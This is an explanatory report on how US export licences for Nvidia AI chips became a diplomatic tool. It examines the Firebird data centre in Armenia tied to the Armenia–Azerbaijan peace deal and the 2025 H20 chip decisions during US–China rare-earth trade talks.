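# Nvidia chip access as a US bargaining chip with China and in the Armenia–Azerbaijan peace deal

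## How a US export licence becomes something to bargain with

The California company Nvidia designs the chips on which many of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems run. It cannot ship its best chips to China or some other countries without an export licence, which is permission from the US government to send a controlled product to a named foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences. In 2025 and 2026 US officials brought this power into diplomacy. Chip access, meaning the permission and practical ability to buy advanced AI chips, became part of US efforts around the peace agreement between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Chip sales also came up in trade talks with China. Whether the US government traded those sales for Chinese concessions has to be judged case by case, separately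 from the Armenian case.

### The chips

An AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers use it for training, which builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, when the finished model answers users. They join thousands of chips into clusters for both. Training usually depends on how fast the chips calculate, while inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory.

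Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips both belong to the Hopper generation, but Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 to meet earlier US limits on sales to China. The next generation is Blackwell, and the US government has not allowed its sale to China. The computing figures for the two Hopper chips come from *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Those for the B300, the flagship Blackwell chip, come from SemiAnalysis' *B300 vs B200*.

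| Chip | Generation | Computing power (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Multiple of the H20 | Memory type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 | 1 | HBM3 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 6.7 | HBM3e (newer, faster) |
| B300 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 15.2 | HBM3e |

The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, with an H200 moving about 4.8 terabytes a second and a B300 moving 8. Nvidia cut the H20's calculating speed but tuned the chip for memory bandwidth, so it remained good value for some inference work. Blackwell chips can calculate with less precise 4-bit numbers, which triples the B300's calculating speed, but at the end of 2025 IFP knew of no leading developer getting the full benefit in training.

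Chinese companies want these chips because the domestic alternatives are weaker and in short supply. In December 2025 the H200 had about 32% more processing power than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027. Huawei's software was also less reliable, especially in large clusters. IFP estimated China's output of AI chips in 2025 at 1–4% of US production.

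The number of chips on a licence is worth arguing over as much as the model, because a buyer who cannot get Blackwells can make up much of the difference with more H200s. IFP estimated that a Chinese laboratory could build a training cluster as powerful as an American one at around 50% extra cost. It calculated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China, and that unlimited H200 sales would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. IFP wrote to warn against large sales, and its estimates are wide. Both ranges depend on how far developers use Blackwell's faster 4-bit calculations, and the second also depends on how many chips Chinese buyers would want.

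### From application to licence

The seller starts the process by applying for a licence. According to the National Law Review, the application typically gives the product's technical specifications, quantity and value, names the buyer and its owners, and says specifically what the buyer will do with the goods, often with a signed certificate and the contracts attached.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the chapter of the export rules on applications, sets the timetable for reviewing them. Within nine days of registering an application, the bureau must approve it, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it, or pass it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must cite a legal and regulatory basis, and one that misses the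 deadline is treated as having no objection.

When the departments disagree, the application goes first to an interagency Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy and then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the commerce secretary chairs. Both bodies decide by majority vote. The last appeal goes to the President.

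Officials must settle an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the clock can stop while they check the buyer, while the applicant negotiates changes, or while BIS holds required consultations with other governments. It can also stop while the State Department seeks a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. So even under the ordinary rules a licence can depend on a foreign government's promise, though that promise concerns the goods rather than a tariff or a border.

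An issued licence covers particular goods, parties and uses, up to a fixed quantity and dollar value, and generally lasts four years. BIS can attach conditions to it, and can revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. It can also order the return of a shipment already on its way.

Congress does not vote on export licences. The rules require advance notice to congressional committees for certain sensitive exports to Iran, North Korea and Syria, the countries the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism, but China is not on that list. The government also spends nothing, because the foreign buyer pays Nvidia. An official can therefore offer chips to another government without a law or a budget, and can adjust how many are sold, when, and to which companies.

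Officials' discretion depends on the licensing policy for the product. Under a "presumption of denial" they start by assuming refusal, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. BIS moved the H200 from the first policy to the second in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve applications under a presumption of denial. As an example of officials' discretion, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) cites the more than $100 billion of exports that BIS reportedly licensed to Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021. The first Trump administration put both companies on the BIS blacklist.

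The same flexibility makes a licence a weaker promise than a treaty or a cash payment, because the US government can revoke it overnight. A licence also permits a sale but doesn't guarantee one. Nvidia must still be willing to ship, the customer must be willing to buy, and the customer's government must allow the import.

### The controls on China, 2022 to early 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, citing security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, mentions the modelling of nuclear explosions as one military use of such chips. US officials also pointed to China's policy of turning commercial technology to military ends. Nvidia responded with two modified chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and slowed the connection between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes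 a second. According to the think tank CSIS (2025), BIS judged that these still offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It extended the controls to them in October 2023, and Nvidia then announced the H20. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and blacklisted 140 more Chinese or Chinese-linked entities. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for most of the world, which the Trump administration withdrew that May. According to former officials cited by the Congressional Research Service, the US had in the past rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate over controls of this kind.

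### China's hold over rare earths

China has comparable leverage through rare earths, 17 metallic elements that manufacturers need for the strong permanent magnets in products such as electric motors, wind turbines and missile guidance systems. Rare earths are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. In 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the permanent magnets. Its share of refining fell to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), as plants in the United States and Malaysia raised output.

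Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, but a carmaker cannot finish the car without magnets that contain them, which gives China leverage. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers cut production or stopped it for a time. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence even to trade certain goods between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the goods' value. Chinese lawyers openly compared this to the "long-arm" reach of US export rules. In November 2025 China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April ones.

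China's rare earth controls were only partly a reply to US trade policy. In *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Sanderson (2026) points out that China built the legal framework before the 2025 tariffs. Fighting in Myanmar, its main foreign source of the heavier rare earths, had also disrupted supplies just before April, so officials may have wanted to keep scarce material at home. Sanderson does read the October measures as a reaction to US tariffs. His trade figures also show how a licensing system can apply pressure without a ban. China's exports of dysprosium oxide, an ingredient of heat-resistant magnets, fell to zero in May 2025, yet its magnet exports for the whole year were higher than in 2024, and the main problem for British companies was delay.

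### Linking one issue to another

Two governments have a reason to trade when each controls something the other needs. The political scientist Paul Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, uses the term issue linkage for talks that combine issues negotiators could have settled separately and settle them as a package. Linkage is useful because a government can make a concession on one issue in return for a concession on another.

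Suppose one country wants to fish in its neighbour's waters, and the neighbour wants water from the first country's reservoir. Each concession is worth 5 to the country that receives it, and the country that makes it loses 3. Neither country would make its concession alone, because it would lose 3 and get nothing in return. If they exchange concessions, each country ends up 2 ahead. The economists Conconi and Perroni argue more generally that such exchanges can allow cooperation where there would otherwise be no room for mutual gain.

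Some historical evidence suggests that this works. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) compared successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers of trade cooperation substantially raised the chance of agreement. Those talks were between prospective allies, so the result applies only loosely to rivals such as the United States and China. An offer can also backfire if the other side sees it as desperate.

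The US has already come close to trading chip exports for rare earth magnets. In July 2025 BIS lifted a licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets for US companies. The requirement covered software rather than Nvidia chips, and later approvals may not have followed the same pattern.

News reports that the United States "traded" or "sold" chip access can describe three kinds of approval. In the first, a foreign government signs an agreement, lowers a tariff or releases goods of its own, and US officials approve chips in return. Only this kind is linkage between states. In the second, the seller pays. The US government has claimed a share of Nvidia's China sales, 15% for the H20 and 25% for the H200, but a payment from an American company to the US Treasury is not a concession by Beijing. In the third, officials approve a sale because they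 think it is good policy. Some supporters of chip exports argue that sales keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers, and an official who believes this has reason to allow them even if China offers nothing. One approval can mix these motives, and a politician may later present a policy choice as something won in negotiations.

Four questions help to tell them apart.

1. What did US officials offer? Approval for a stated number of chips is a firmer offer than a willingness to consider applications, and an H20 is a much smaller offer than an H200.
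2. What did the other side give back, and who gave it? A concession has to come from the foreign government, and it has to be something that government would not have done anyway.
3. Who says so? An official may have described the exchange on the record, unnamed sources may have described it to a reporter, or observers may have inferred it because one event followed another. Timing alone is weak evidence, since busy negotiations produce many coincidences. Licensing records offer outsiders little help: as of August 2025, BIS had not published its customary annual reports on trade with China since 2022.
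4. Did the chips arrive? In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had yet to sell any H200s to China. As Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported, that was two months after President Trump had decided to allow the shipments.

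## The Armenian data centre in the Armenia–Azerbaijan peace deal

On 4 September 2026, Robbie Whelan reported in The Wall Street Journal that US negotiators had offered Armenia wider approval to buy Nvidia chips as an inducement to reach a preliminary peace agreement with Azerbaijan. His sources were people involved in the talks. The chips were for a data centre that Firebird, a US cloud-computing company, was planning near the Armenian town of Hrazdan. The claim that the United States secured the agreement in exchange for chips comes from The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*, published on 6 September, which relies on Whelan's report.

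The bargain was with Armenia, and China was not a party to it. The article mentions China only in passing, in a reference to an earlier Next Web piece about a meeting between the head of the chipmaker AMD and China's vice-premier.

US officials call the use of chip access as an inducement to other governments "chip diplomacy". The Journal treated Armenia as one of the most striking examples so far. According to the Armenian news agency Armenpress' summary of the report, *Pashinyan has clear public mandate to establish peace with Azerbaijan*, this is because the US had offered technology to other countries to reach economic agreements, but here did so to advance a peace process.

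Armenia and Azerbaijan, two former Soviet republics, fought for decades over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region of Azerbaijan where most people were Armenian. The Bulwark's *Who Deserves Credit for the Armenia–Azerbaijan Peace Deal?* recounts that Azerbaijan seized all of it in 2023 and forced 100,000 ethnic Armenians into Armenia. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, was therefore negotiating after a defeat, and a treaty would be hard to defend at home. JAMnews' *Armenia is building AI factory with Nvidia chips* cites the Journal's report that US officials thought he needed tangible economic gains to offset the political damage.

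### From the first application to the opening

Firebird's project was under way before the peace agreement. Armenpress reported that the company announced a $500 million partnership with the Armenian government in June 2025. It planned to start with thousands of Blackwell chips in 2026 and to leave room for more than 100 megawatts of capacity, meaning the electrical power the data centre can use. Firebird first applied for a licence for about 6,000 processors.

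The same month, the team of Steve Witkoff, President Trump's special envoy, drew up a document on the peace process. According to Armenpress, citing the Journal, the plan included closer economic ties between Armenia and the United States, support for Armenia's technology industry, and export licences for Firebird's chips. Kristina Kvien, then the US ambassador in Yerevan, also went to Commerce Department officials in person to ask whether they could authorise the sale, according to Ostiller's *US Promised Armenia Nvidia Chips as Part of Azerbaijan Peace Deal*. So at least part of the US government had linked the chips to the peace process about two months before any agreement.

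On 8 August 2025 Trump received Pashinyan and Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, at the White House. The meeting produced a joint declaration, and the Armenian and Azerbaijani foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty, which confirmed its wording but did not bring it into force. The US and Armenia also signed three memorandums that day, including one on AI and semiconductors. The US Department of State's *United States Publishes Documents from Historic Armenia and Azerbaijan Meeting* (2025) lists it with the peace declaration.

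That memorandum is much weaker than a promise of chips. The full text, in Hetq's *Texts of Three MOUs Signed by Armenia and the U.S*, does not mention Firebird, Nvidia or any quantity of chips. The two governments said they would work towards raising Armenia's "assessed status" under US export controls, and would cooperate to stop AI resources from being diverted to others. The memorandum creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. If American negotiators promised a licence, they did so outside the published documents.

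Armenian and American officials were still discussing an export licence after the August summit, Armenpress reported, and Firebird received its first one in November 2025. According to Armenpress' *Armenian Prime Minister thanks Trump for greenlighting Nvidia exports for major project*, Pashinyan said he had recently spoken to Trump about investors' worries over the procedure, and he thanked the White House for responding promptly. The summit had evidently not settled the matter, since Pashinyan had to raise it with Trump again.

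The larger approval came in February 2026, during Vice President JD Vance's visit to Yerevan. Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* reported that it covered a further 41,000 GB300s. A GB300 combines the B300 with a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also designs. Vance said the United States had "proudly approved" the deal.

Firebird opened the Hrazdan site on 8 August 2026, exactly a year after the White House meeting. David Allen, the senior American diplomat in Armenia, attended, as did a deputy prime minister of Kazakhstan.

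### How large the project is

Published figures for the project range from 15 megawatts to more than 400, mostly because they describe different stages. *Armenia's new AI factory is a US export licence made physical* (Constantin, 2026) gives the specification of the hall that opened. The Armenian prime minister's office published slightly different numbers and a much larger target in *Peace is a turning point* (2026). NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia* describes the company's plan for the site.

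| Stage | Processors | Power | Investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project licensed in November 2025 | Blackwell, number not given | 100 MW | $500 million at first | Armenpress, from Bloomberg |
| Hall opened in August 2026 | 6,144 B200s | 15 MW | $500 million | Constantin |
| The same hall, official figures | More than 6,000 | About 18 MW | $500 million | Prime minister's office |
| Extra licence of February 2026 | 41,000 GB300s | Not given | $4 billion | Armenpress |
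| Full project as the Journal described it | About 70,000 | Not given | Could exceed $5 billion | Armenpress |
| Firebird's plan for the end of 2027 | More than 70,000 | 300 MW | Not given | NVIDIA |
| Armenian government's target for the end of 2027 | More than 100,000 | More than 400 MW | Not given | Prime minister's office |

Xinhua's *Flagship AI factory opens in Armenia* (2026) also gives $5 billion as the expected total for two phases. The Next Web took its figures of roughly 70,000 processors and $5 billion from other outlets' coverage of the Journal's reporting.

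The licences announced so far do not cover all 70,000 planned processors. The first application was for about 6,000 and the February licence added 41,000, for a total of about 47,000. The remaining 23,000 or so would need another licence, unless one has been granted but not announced. The prime minister's office also expects the next phase to use about 50,000 processors from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but the licence it credits is for GB300s, which are Blackwells. Licences cover particular goods, so Firebird would presumably need permission to switch to Rubin.

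The hall that opened in August contains about as many processors as Firebird had requested before the summit. The extra chips, which the Journal connects most closely with the peace agreement, belong to a later phase. The Next Web was therefore premature in calling Hrazdan the data centre "those chips went to".

### Who has confirmed the exchange

The central claim, that negotiators offered the chips as an inducement, rests on the Journal's unnamed sources and on the Witkoff document, which nobody has published. The Journal also quoted at least five people by name.

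Kvien came closest to confirming it. The Armenian newspaper Aravot (2026) reported that, after leaving her post, she called the Nvidia component a very important piece of the puzzle. She had lobbied for the licence herself, so she knew how the American side had handled it, but she also had some reason to think well of the result.

Steve Daines, a US senator who has made several official trips to the region, called Firebird "the most tangible thing" that Pashinyan could present as a result of peace. Ostiller quotes him as saying, "Getting the chips was a crucial political win." Daines was describing how the chips helped Pashinyan with Armenian voters, and did not say that Pashinyan would have refused to sign without them.

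Rev Lebaredian, an Nvidia vice-president of Armenian descent, said that "for this administration, chip diplomacy is front and center". He called Nvidia's presence and investment in Armenia "a big factor in creating the conditions by which peace can unfold". He did not mention a licence offered in return for a signature, so his remarks are weaker than The Next Web's reading of them as an on-the-record statement that the US had used chips as a bargaining tool between the two states. Lebaredian also has a reason to describe the business as a contribution to peace, because Nvidia sells the chips and intends to invest in Firebird.

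The Armenian government has not denied the connection, but it presents the AI agreement as a benefit of peace rather than its reason for seeking it. Pashinyan's spokesperson, Melania Harutyunyan, told the Journal that the agreements signed in Washington, including the one on AI, were "important peace dividends offered to Armenia". She said that peace with Azerbaijan had been the government's most important promise and that voters had given Pashinyan a clear mandate for it.

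Pashinyan had said much the same at the opening a month earlier. He called the White House summit "of essential and key importance" to the data centre, in remarks his office published. He also recalled having to explain, in September 2025, why he had come home from the United States with only a memorandum of intent on technology. This fits the American view that he needed something to show voters, and means that for several months he had very little to show them.

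In response, Hikmet Hajiyev, an aide to Azerbaijani President Ilham Aliyev, told the Journal, "We won the war and also wanted to achieve peace," according to JAMnews.

In a Washington Examiner article that Trump shared on the day the Journal's report appeared, Witkoff credited the agreement to Trump's emphasis on practical results and to the choices of the two leaders. PAN.am's *Trump shares Witkoff article on Armenia-Azerbaijan peace* summarises the article and mentions the planned transport route through Armenia, but not chips. Later that month, PAN.am reported, Witkoff said that all the preconditions for a deal had already been in place, unlike in many other conflicts, and called both leaders extremely pragmatic. If he is right, the chips cannot have mattered very much, although a negotiator has little reason to publicise what he offered.

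### Cause, sweetener or reward

As JAMnews points out, Washington mainly supplied the export licence, while investors are financing both the processors and the buildings. The US government gave Armenia no chips, so "paid" is the wrong word. American companies also stand to use most of the capacity. OC Media, citing Bloomberg, reported that Firebird would sell 80% of it to firms based in the United States and keep 20% for companies in Armenia. The Next Web describes an export licence as closer to a visa than to a subsidy, which is a better description than its headline.

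The licence might still count as payment in the sense of something valuable given up to get something in return. But it could have caused the agreement only if Armenia would not have signed without it. None of the published evidence shows this, and several facts suggest otherwise. The two foreign ministries announced that they had agreed on the treaty's text in March 2025, three months before Witkoff's team wrote its document. In the month before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named Russia's loss of influence after its invasion of Ukraine as a major reason the talks could advance. It also pointed to the money to be made from a transport corridor linking Europe to Central Asia. The Bulwark went further and argued that the United States had had "remarkably little influence" on the conflict and a good deal of luck.

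That last judgement probably goes too far, because initialling a text at the White House is a further step beyond agreeing on it, and the Americans did push for speed. Pashinyan said a US adviser, Aryeh Lightstone, came to Yerevan in May 2025 and told him Trump wanted a deal within a month.

The Witkoff document and Kvien's visit to the Commerce Department both came before the summit. If the Journal has described them correctly, the chips were part of the American plan from at least June and were not purely a reward that the US decided on afterwards, although the dates of the two licences fit that reading.

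The data centre is best described as a sweetener that the US delivered late. American officials offered Pashinyan something he could show to voters, he took a political risk he was already inclined to take, and the US granted the licences three and six months later. This is issue linkage, because a concession on technology helped to win a concession on a peace treaty. The offer probably made the agreement easier to defend and quicker to reach, though outsiders cannot tell how much quicker.

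The US might have approved the chips even without a peace process. When Firebird received its first licence, the administration was already relaxing its limits on AI chip exports, and Commersant's *AI startup Firebird gets US approval to use Nvidia chips* describes the company as one of many Nvidia partners trying to build data centres in distant places. An application for 6,000 processors from an American company could well have succeeded on its own. A link to the peace deal is easier to believe for the later 41,000, because the Journal reports that the US agreed to them after the preliminary agreement and Vance announced them on an official visit.

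### What is still unpublished

Nobody has published the terms or conditions of either licence. The Commerce Department has not said publicly whether it can make an export licence depend on a diplomatic outcome, which The Next Web calls the first question a lawyer would ask.

It is also unclear what would happen to the approval if the agreement failed. As of September 2026, the two countries had begun to trade but had not signed the treaty. Since licences are revocable, the US could in principle stop the remaining shipments, but that threat would weaken as the chips arrived. It would also be awkward to use if Azerbaijan withdrew, because Armenia would lose the remaining chips for a failure it had not caused.

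JAMnews gives a fairly long list of what Azerbaijan received, although The Next Web wrote that there was no public account of it. Trump suspended Section 907, a US law that restricts direct aid to Azerbaijan, though Congress has not repealed it. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe closed the Minsk Process, its mediation effort on Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan had long demanded the closure, and both foreign ministers requested it at the Washington meeting. In February 2026, Azerbaijan and the United States signed a partnership charter that mentions AI data centres, defence supplies and energy. Vance also promised patrol boats during the trip on which the charter was signed.

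Most of this is political or has yet to happen. The charter names no company, sum or number of chips for the data centres, and there is no public evidence that the boats have arrived. The route Azerbaijan wanted across Armenia to Nakhchivan, which Armenia separates from the rest of Azerbaijan, has not opened. It is unknown whether American negotiators privately promised Azerbaijan anything to match Armenia's licences. Hajiyev's reply implies that Azerbaijan had not needed such an offer.

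### Kazakhstan and the Gulf

In June 2026 Kazakhstan signed a $10 billion agreement with Firebird for a project called Data Center Valley. The Next Web sees this as part of a pattern and concludes that Firebird looks like an instrument of American diplomacy. Firebird's chief executive lent this view some support after the first Armenian approval, when he told Bloomberg that the company was already discussing similar licences for other emerging markets with the Bureau of Industry and Security, as OC Media reported. But The Next Web names nothing that Kazakhstan gave the US government in return, and linkage requires a concession. Commercial motives are enough to explain the expansion, since Firebird (2026) wants 2 gigawatts of capacity in Armenia, Kazakhstan and other markets by the end of 2028, and Nvidia gains customers wherever Firebird builds.

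The Gulf states are a closer match because the US negotiated with their governments. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the bureau issued licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the United Arab Emirates, under an AI agreement the two countries had reached in May. Commersant reported that approval for Saudi Arabia was expected in November 2025, around the time of its crown prince's visit to the White House. Those were economic bargains that did not involve a peace treaty. The Next Web also discusses G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that is considering selling a majority stake to American companies to keep its access to chips after April 2027. G42's case differs from Armenia's, although the article calls the instrument "identical". Armenia's government received chip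 access around a diplomatic agreement, whereas G42 is a company that may change its owners to satisfy the US. The nearest Chinese parallel to Armenia is the 2025 negotiation over the H20, in which both sides were governments.

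## The H20 chip in the 2025 Geneva and London trade talks

In April 2025 China and the United States each began to require licences for exports that the other's companies depended on. China restricted rare earths and magnets on 4 April, and five days later the US government told Nvidia it could not ship H20 chips to China without a licence. The US reversed that decision in July, after talks in Geneva and London. In June American officials had said the H20 was not part of any bargain over rare earths, but in July they said it was.

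### Two new controls in April

China began requiring licences to export certain medium and heavy rare earth items two days after President Trump ordered new tariffs. According to the IEA's *Export controls on certain medium and heavy rare earth items* (2025), the rule took effect immediately, and the official reasons were national security and China's non-proliferation obligations. However, Cheng and Ma (2025) described the controls as a countermeasure to the tariffs in *China strikes back with rare earth curbs, new tariffs*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily. The controls cannot have been a response to the H20 restriction, because the US had not yet imposed it.

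US officials had been working on that restriction for months. In February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with a powerful chatbot, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported for NPR that a staff shortage at BIS had helped delay the rules, but that they were ready to take effect in the second week of April. Chinese companies anticipated the rules and reportedly bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year.

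On 4 April Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. Two people who knew of the plan told NPR that the White House then put it on hold, and one of them said Nvidia had promised new investment in American data centres. NPR published this on 9 April, the same day the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

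According to a stock-market filing by Nvidia (2025), the official reason for the requirement was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The H20 still had plenty of both, despite its reduced calculating speed. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, cite IFP's claim that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, very likely in breach of existing limits on supercomputers.

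Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments, but the charge came to $4.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next.

### The bargains in Geneva and London

The first talks, in Geneva, ended with a joint statement on 12 May. Each side suspended 24 percentage points of its new tariffs for 90 days, kept the remaining 10%, and cancelled the increases it had added later in April. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China also promised to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken since 2 April. This wording fits the rare earth controls, though the statement mentions neither them nor chips. The US made no matching promise about its own export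 controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) says that, apart from the tariffs, "Other U.S. measures will remain in place."

American negotiators thought they had secured rare earths in Geneva, but China issued export licences more slowly than they had expected. In late May the US restricted more exports to China, including jet engines and chip design software.

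The two sides met again in London on 9 June. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American team, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese one. Export Compliance Daily's *US Offers to Lift Some Chip Controls* (2025) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that day that he expected a "handshake", after which the US would ease export controls and China would release rare earths in volume. He said the offer covered other semiconductors but not the H20.

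The negotiators agreed on a framework late on 10 June, according to PBS (2025). The next day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Bessent whether the administration planned to give China more access to advanced chips. Bessent replied that it had "done just the opposite" by restricting the H20, which he called "a very upper-end chip" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals*, 2025).

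On 27 June Bessent announced that the two countries had signed an agreement to make magnets and rare earths easier to obtain (Fortune, 2025). In early July the US lifted the restrictions the two sides had discussed in London. Geopolitechs' *The third day of Jensen Huang’s visit to Beijing* identifies these as the controls on chip design software, ethane and aircraft engines.

The exchange was a clear case of issue linkage. Hassett described it in advance, both governments carried out their parts, and China's commerce ministry later called the American step reciprocal. The H20 was still restricted when the exchange was complete.

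### What officials said about the H20

On 14 July Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20, as Kurtenbach reported in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (2025). Its rival AMD received the same assurance about its MI308 chip, according to a Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives. Lutnick explained the decision the next day in a Reuters interview that Malay Mail (2025) published, and Bessent spoke to Bloomberg.

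China's commerce ministry responded on 18 July in a statement, which Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025) translates in full. Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025) reports that Lutnick discussed the subject again on 23 July, shortly before a third round of talks in Stockholm. The same publication's *Nvidia, AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be 'Beta Test' for Future Export Deals* (2025) reports that Bessent did so in August.

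| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Position on the H20 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Hassett | The US would not lift controls on "very, very high end Nvidia stuff" | Export Compliance Daily |
| 11 June | Bessent | "There is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" | Export Compliance Daily |
| 15 July | Lutnick | "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" | Malay Mail |
| 15 July | Bessent | The controls were "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" | Advisor Perspectives |
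| 18 July | China's commerce ministry | The US had "taken the initiative" to approve the sales | Pekingnology |
| 23 July | Lutnick | The US had offered to remove the controls if China loosened its limits on magnets | Export Compliance Daily |
| 13 August | Bessent | "There are no national security concerns here" | Export Compliance Daily |

Bessent's statements of 11 June and 15 July are hard to reconcile. The London talks had finished the night before he spoke to the senators on 11 June, so he already knew what the two sides had discussed. He may have meant in June that nobody had agreed to a direct swap, and in July, when he said "It was all part of a mosaic," that the H20 had been one source of pressure among several.

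### A trade for rare earths

The best evidence that chip sales were part of a trade is that two of the three lead American negotiators said so on the record. Lutnick told CNBC that the promise to resume sales was part of "the magnets deal", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025). Outside analysts also connected the decision with the trade truce, including Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum Group, who made that case to Fortune (2025).

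But both men had a reason to present the approval as something the US had received concessions for, because members of Congress from both parties were already objecting to it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the decision "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position, and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, demanded clarification. Lutnick gave Reuters no details of what the two sides had exchanged.

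China's commerce ministry described two separate events. It said that in early July the US had lifted the restrictions discussed in London, and that Washington had "now" announced the H20 approval on its own initiative. The ministry did not say outright that the chip had been outside the London deal, but Trivium China also read the statement as contradicting the American account (*China denies asking for Nvidia H20 chip approval*, 2025). China had reasons to deny a trade. It presents rare earth licences as routine decisions under its law, and admitting that it had bargained for the H20 would have shown how much its companies wanted the chip.

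The order of events supports the Chinese version. In Geneva, China promised to remove its countermeasures in return for lower tariffs. In London, it promised rare earths again in return for an end to the May restrictions. The US had already made concessions twice to get the magnets by the time Nvidia made its announcement, so it is difficult to name anything China gave for the H20 in particular. Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the administration had eased the controls "seemingly without securing anything in return". In her letter to Lutnick, Shaheen (2025) added that China had tightened its own controls on electric-car battery technology the same day.

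Lutnick's remarks of 23 July could reconcile the two accounts. The journalist Nystedt (2025) quotes him as saying of the H20 controls that "they'll come off as the Chinese deliver their magnets". Nvidia still had only an assurance, so US officials could hold back the licences if the magnets stopped. They could have set that condition without China's agreement. In that case the H20 was an incentive for China to keep a promise it had already made, which is a weaker form of linkage than a negotiated swap.

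### Huang's lobbying and the argument for dependence

Of the explanations for Trump's decision, Huang's lobbying has the most direct evidence. OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, an excerpt from a New York Times report, says that Huang travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House. In the week before the announcement, he met Trump in the Oval Office for nearly an hour, with the White House AI adviser David Sacks supporting him. Two people familiar with the meeting told The New York Times that by the end Trump had said Nvidia's chips could return to China.

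But lobbying had failed for the previous three months. On 14 April, the day the government made the licence requirement indefinite, Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States. In May another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said that officials had "huge respect for Jensen" but that both parties still worried about what would happen to the chips in China. Something else had probably made Trump more willing by July, most likely the improvement in relations with China. By then Secretary of State Marco Rubio was talking of a strong desire on both sides for a summit.

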